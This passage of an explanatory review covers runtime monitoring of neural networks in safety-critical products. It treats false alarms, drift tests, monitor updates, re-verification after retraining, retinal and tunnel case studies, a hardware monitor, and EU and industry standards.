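Only the last rule has a tolerable false-alarm rate, and it would usually miss the deadline for the pedestrian. That rule suits faults that persist and cause damage slowly. For sudden dangers, engineers need a better monitor or a milder response, such as easing off the accelerator after one flag and braking hard only after several.

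The false-alarm times in the table are also optimistic, because successive pictures are not independent. An odd shadow that triggers a flag will probably still be there a tenth of a second later. If false flags always came in runs of ten, a 1.03 per cent flag rate would mean one run about every 97 seconds, and every run would set off all three rules. Sateesan and Dushku recommend testing such rules on recordings in their original order.

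### Detecting that conditions have changed

A change in the share of flagged pictures over days or weeks can show that conditions have changed. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 works, distinguishes data drift, where the inputs change, from concept drift, where the relationship between inputs and correct answers changes. Correct answers are often unavailable in operation, so engineers watch for changes in the inputs and the mix of predictions instead.

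A monitor of a network's internal values can detect data drift but not pure concept drift. If a hospital lowered the threshold at which it counts an eye as diseased, the photographs and the network's internal values would not change, but some of the network's answers would be wrong.

Testing repeatedly for drift increases the chance of detecting a change that hasn't happened. Suppose a monitor normally flags 1 per cent of pictures, and engineers test every day whether that rate has risen, with a 5 per cent risk each time of wrongly finding a rise. Over 20 independent tests, the chance of making that mistake at least once is 64 per cent. A sequential test limits the total risk, however often the engineers check.

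Such a test can work like a betting game. The monitor starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on each picture that the flag rate has risen. A flag multiplies the wealth by 5, and a picture without one multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. If the true rate is still 1 per cent, the bets gain nothing on average, because the average factor is 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × 0.95/0.99 = 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance of the wealth reaching 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however long the monitor runs. Three flags in the first 47 pictures would be enough to reach 20. The bets are fair only if each picture has at most a 1 per cent chance of a flag whatever came before it, so engineers should use pictures taken far enough apart for this to hold.

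Two papers from October 2026 develop tests of this kind. Both tests monitor certificates, such as barrier certificates, not activation patterns. The test by Cao and colleagues covers one run of the robot at a time. If the chance of a false alarm is limited to 5 per cent per run, a hundred healthy runs could produce five false alarms on average. To limit the chance of any false alarm to 5 per cent over all hundred runs, engineers would have to allow only 0.05 per cent per run, which raises the alarm level from 20 to 2,000 and delays detection.

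Engineers can also make the test more sensitive early in a run, but this weakens the guarantee on false alarms. When Cao and colleagues did this for the robot arm, the guaranteed limit on false alarms rose from 10 to about 27 per cent per run, though the test raised no alarms in fault-free runs. The arm left its workspace despite the stop in 11 per cent of faulty runs, compared with 22 per cent with the ordinary constant alarm level.

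The monitor in *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) limits the risk over unlimited time. It uses past observations to set how much to bet, and one version gives more weight to observations from similar states of the system. This helps when a certificate fails only in certain places, such as a steep stretch where a robot keeps slipping. In a simulated building with a heating loss of 8 per cent, that version detected the problem in all 50 runs, after a median of 3,043 observations. With a loss of 12 per cent, it needed 732. Versions that did not take the state into account detected neither loss in any run.

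Small changes can go undetected for a long time. When Giacobbe and colleagues reduced another controller's output by 5 per cent, the certificate's condition failed at every step, but each version of the monitor raised an alarm in fewer than half the runs. With a 20 per cent reduction, every version raised an alarm in every run.

### Labelling flagged inputs and updating the monitor

If alarms keep coming from a harmless kind of input, or from a new object that the network should learn, engineers have to update the monitor or the network. *Into the Unknown* (Lukina, Schilling and Henzinger, 2020) describes a system that makes these updates while the network is running. It asks a person to label every flagged input, and the label determines which of the two to update.

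They replace the box monitor's yes-or-no check with a distance. This distance is the factor by which the box around a cluster of training values must grow from the cluster's centre to include the new values. Initially, the monitor flags any distance above 1.

If the person says that the network was right, the flag was a false alarm. Once fewer than 90 per cent of the flags are justified, the system recalculates the cluster centres and raises the threshold for that class. The size of the increase depends on how many examples of the class it has:

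new threshold = old threshold + (distance − old threshold) × s*/s

Here s is the number of examples collected and s* is the number needed to learn a new class, which was 300 for handwritten digits. If the threshold is 1 and a false alarm occurs at a distance of 1.5, with 600 examples collected, the threshold rises to 1.25.

If the network was wrong, the system stores the input with its correct label. When it has enough examples of a new class, it retrains the end of the network with an additional output and builds a new monitor.

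Lukina and colleagues trained networks on about half the classes in each of five data sets, then showed them all the classes. They limited the number of questions to the person to 5 per cent of the data set, or 10 per cent for the set of letters and digits:

| Data | Justified flags, distance monitor | Justified flags, box monitor | Justified flags, confidence below 0.9 | Accuracy after updates | Accuracy when trained on all classes |
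|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 81% | 60% | 71% | 97% | 99% |
| Clothing | 74% | 54% | 70% | 79% | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 75% | 61% | 53% | 54% | 79% |
| Traffic signs | 67% | 70% | 75% | 87% | 88% |
| Letters and digits | 81% | 71% | 69% | 71% | 86% |

The distance monitor led to the fewest unnecessary questions on four of the five data sets. But about half the inputs belonged to unknown classes at first, so even flagging inputs at random would have been correct about half the time. New kinds of object are much rarer on a road, so a far larger share of the questions there would be about false alarms.

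The method also needs somebody who can answer immediately, and Lukina and colleagues point out that for some medical images no such person may exist. Retraining takes from about a minute and a half for digits (including the new monitor) to 46 minutes for CIFAR-10. Lukina and colleagues use the retrained network to support the monitor and do not intend it to replace the original. That seems wise for a safety-critical product, since nobody has yet checked the retrained network.

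If engineers label only flagged inputs, the mistakes that the monitor misses never reach the training data. For example, if the network misclassifies a cyclist and the monitor raises no alarm, nobody labels that picture. The measured accuracy is also misleading, because it comes only from flagged inputs. Engineers should also label a random sample of the inputs that raised no alarm.

### What to prove and measure again

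An update can invalidate evidence collected before release. How much of it depends on which part changes:

| Change | Monitor | Proof about the last layers | Metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| New values in the monitored set, same network | Measure detection and false alarms again | Check the wider ranges until they fit inside the old ones | Those of the network stay valid |
| New weights after the watched layer | Sort the records by class again, because predictions may have changed | Check the layers with new weights | Repeat all that use the network's output |
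| New weights before the watched layer | Record the training data again | Start from the new set | Repeat all that use the network |

Scenario coverage depends only on the data, so retraining alone leaves it unchanged. In experiments with the model car, Cheng and Yan kept the convolutional layers fixed and retrained only the later layers. The monitored values stayed the same, so the monitor and the proof could still start from the same set.

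After retraining, the old proof may fail at any layer whose weights have changed, but Cheng and Yan can check the layers separately. For each layer, a verifier checks whether all inputs within the old proof's ranges still produce outputs within its ranges for that layer. If every layer passes and the last one produces only permitted outputs, the property holds for the retrained network. Each check involves a single layer, and all the checks can run at the same time.

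If one layer fails, engineers widen its ranges and proceed as they would for an enlarged set. In the worst case the wider ranges never fit inside the old ones again, and the engineers have to verify the whole network from the beginning.

When only the set has grown, it can be even quicker to use a Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the output can change relative to a change in the input. Suppose the old proof shows that the output lies between 1 and 8, and any output from −10 to 10 is safe. If every new input is within 0.02 of an old one and the constant is 100, the output can change by at most 2, so it lies between −1 and 10 and is still safe.

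### Retinal screening

The two industrial projects from 2019 and 2020 show how such evidence affected real decisions. Sahu and colleagues work for fortiss and the two companies that developed the products, so they were reporting on their own work.

Ubotica's developers, who made the retinal product, started with a network trained on everyday pictures, added two layers of 1,024 and 512 neurons, and trained it on a public collection of 9,316 diseased and 25,810 healthy eyes. During training, they used the dependability metrics to watch how the neurons responded, and saw diseased eyes come to activate more neurons and healthy eyes fewer. They found this reassuring because recognising a disease should depend on finding features that a healthy eye lacks.

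Coverage of pairs of neurons rose from about 36 per cent to around 60, then fell to about 34. The developers took the fall to mean that the network was using fewer neurons and that they could remove some of it. They removed 74 per cent, which cut prediction time by more than half and lowered accuracy only from 77.0 to 76.9 per cent.

That average includes a loss on diseased eyes, where accuracy matters most. The smaller network correctly identified 59.1 per cent of them, down from 63.0, so it would miss 39 more in every thousand. Its results on healthy eyes improved slightly. The overall accuracy is unimpressive anyway, because calling every eye in this collection healthy would be right about 74 per cent of the time.

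Noise affected the two classes differently. Gaussian noise, a random grain over the whole image, cut the average confidence by about 50 per cent for diseased eyes but only 10 per cent for healthy ones. Isolated black and white dots cut it by about 80 per cent for healthy eyes and 5 per cent for diseased ones. The developers suspected that the grain hides small lesions and that the dots look like lesions.

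The monitor compared the activation pattern of each of 3,483 images with the training data, using a Hamming radius of 0. Adding up the published counts gives:

| Training images with the same pattern | Images | Network wrong | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only from the predicted class | 3,334 | 720 (22%) | 87–95% |
| From both classes | 122 | 55 (45%) | 51–53% |
| None | 27 | 9 (33%) | 92–98% |

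The confidence ranges in the table are averages for groups of images, so some images with unseen patterns may have scored below the developers' reported minimum of 92 per cent.

The monitor would have caught only 9 of the network's 784 errors, and its alarms coincided with errors hardly more often than expected by chance. Patterns that occurred in both classes were a better warning, though the confidence score of about one half already provided the same warning. The monitor could not distinguish the other 720 errors from ordinary examples of the wrong class.

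The layer has 512 neurons but produced surprisingly few new patterns, which may be because few of the neurons changed state. For diseased eyes, coverage was only 600 of the 1,024 possible neuron states (two per neuron). This means that 424 neurons never changed state, so the patterns could differ only in the bits for the other 88 neurons.

Ubotica's application also uses the patterns in a new way. It shows doctors training images whose patterns resemble the current patient's, so that they can compare the cases themselves. This gives them more information than a score. But for most of the network's errors, the images with a matching pattern come from the wrong class and appear to support the wrong answer. To catch such an error, a doctor has to look closely enough to notice that the eyes don't really look alike.

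### Road tunnels

The Turkish company ISSD built its tunnel system on YOLOv3, a standard object detector, to replace an older program. Coverage of neuron pairs was about 25 per cent with 40 images and barely higher with 509, so the developers recommended removing unused parts of this network too.

All six kinds of noise tested, including snow, fog and Gaussian noise, cut the detector's confidence by 95 per cent on average. The developers retrained it with noisy images and produced one model that coped better with weather and another that coped better with camera noise. They chose the second because snow and haze affect only the cameras near the entrances, while camera noise can occur anywhere in the tunnel.

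Retraining helped only slightly. The version that did best against camera noise still lost 92 to 93 per cent of its confidence. A confidence of 0.9 would fall to about 0.07, compared with 0.045 before retraining, and most systems would discard the detection in either case.

The new system did much better than the old one on clean video. In a 32-minute test recording, it found all 97 stationary vehicles and all 186 pedestrians, while the old program missed 19 vehicles and 6 pedestrians. False reports fell from 57 to 27. However, one short recording gives little evidence of how the system performs in rare conditions.

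The developers do without a runtime monitor because human operators cross-check the system, but this safeguard is weaker than it sounds. The developers themselves say that tunnels need automatic detection because operators lose concentration when watching many cameras. An operator can easily dismiss a false report but is much less likely to notice a pedestrian the system did not report.

### A monitor in hardware

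Sateesan and Dushku built their monitor on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure. The monitor is a laboratory prototype, tested on one small CIFAR-10 network. It checks only eight numbers, including the average of the input, the largest value in a late layer and the softmax confidence. For each class it stores a range for every number, and it flags an input if any number falls outside its range. Sateesan and Dushku deliberately set the ranges to leave out about 1 per cent of the training inputs, so the monitor lacks the box monitor's containment guarantee.

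The check takes two clock cycles, about 15 nanoseconds at the chip's maximum speed, and uses 7 per cent of the chip's logic cells. The estimated power is 151 milliwatts. The 15 nanoseconds don't include the time a separate processor needs to calculate the eight numbers. The chip sends its alarm to the processor and directly to an external safety controller, which can react even if the main software is busy.

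The monitor is best at detecting damage to the network itself. Sateesan and Dushku flipped random bits in the stored weights, as a memory fault or an attacker might. Eight of the 18 damaged versions worked as well as before, and the monitor flagged about 1 per cent of their inputs, which is no more than normal. The other ten lost 50 to 74 percentage points of accuracy, and the monitor flagged 66.5 to 100 per cent of their inputs. The 18 versions came from only three random sequences of bit flips, so they are weaker evidence than 18 independent tests would be. When the weights were stored in 8 bits, the monitor flagged every input to all five seriously damaged versions. However, each of those versions contained a weight that was no longer a valid number, which a much simpler check would find.

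This fills a gap in the toolkit's safety argument, which assumes that somebody else handles hardware faults. The monitor detects few unfamiliar inputs. It flagged 13.6 per cent of pictures of house numbers, 15.3 per cent of pictures in heavy artificial fog, and between 1 and 16 per cent of successful attacks, depending on the method. It did well only on pictures with severely altered contrast, flagging 76 per cent of them, because one of its eight numbers measures contrast directly.

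Their tests also give a real example of a good AUROC alongside a poor detection rate. The entropy of the output, which measures how evenly the network spreads its confidence, had an AUROC of 0.836 on house numbers, but it detected only 2.8 per cent of them when false alarms were limited to 1 per cent.

### Rules and standards

An amendment in July 2026 postponed most of the duties that the EU's AI Act places on providers of high-risk AI systems. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they apply from 2 December 2027 in listed areas such as critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products like medical devices. A tunnel system would probably come under the earlier date and a retinal screening product under the later one.

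The Act requires providers to collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its life, and to plan how they will do this. The plan no longer has to follow a European Commission template, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Act doesn't prescribe a particular kind of monitor or a false-alarm rate.

Updates can also have legal consequences. A high-risk system on the market before the relevant date comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly after that date, although a separate rule covers systems for public authorities. A company that keeps retraining an older network will have to judge when the changes become significant.

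Cars and aircraft have their own EU safety laws, and most of the AI Act's duties don't apply to them directly. In a 2024 concept paper, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks applicants to build systems that can monitor whether their inputs stay within the operational design domain and their outputs within set limits. The paper is non-binding guidance.

For road vehicles, ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary specification from 2024, extends safety work on AI components into operation. Cheng and Yan noted in 2020 that two earlier documents on automated driving, ISO TR 4804 and UL 4600, already recommended monitoring abnormal cases in use, either live or afterwards. Analysing recordings afterwards can improve the next version of the network, but it cannot help the car during the recorded drive.
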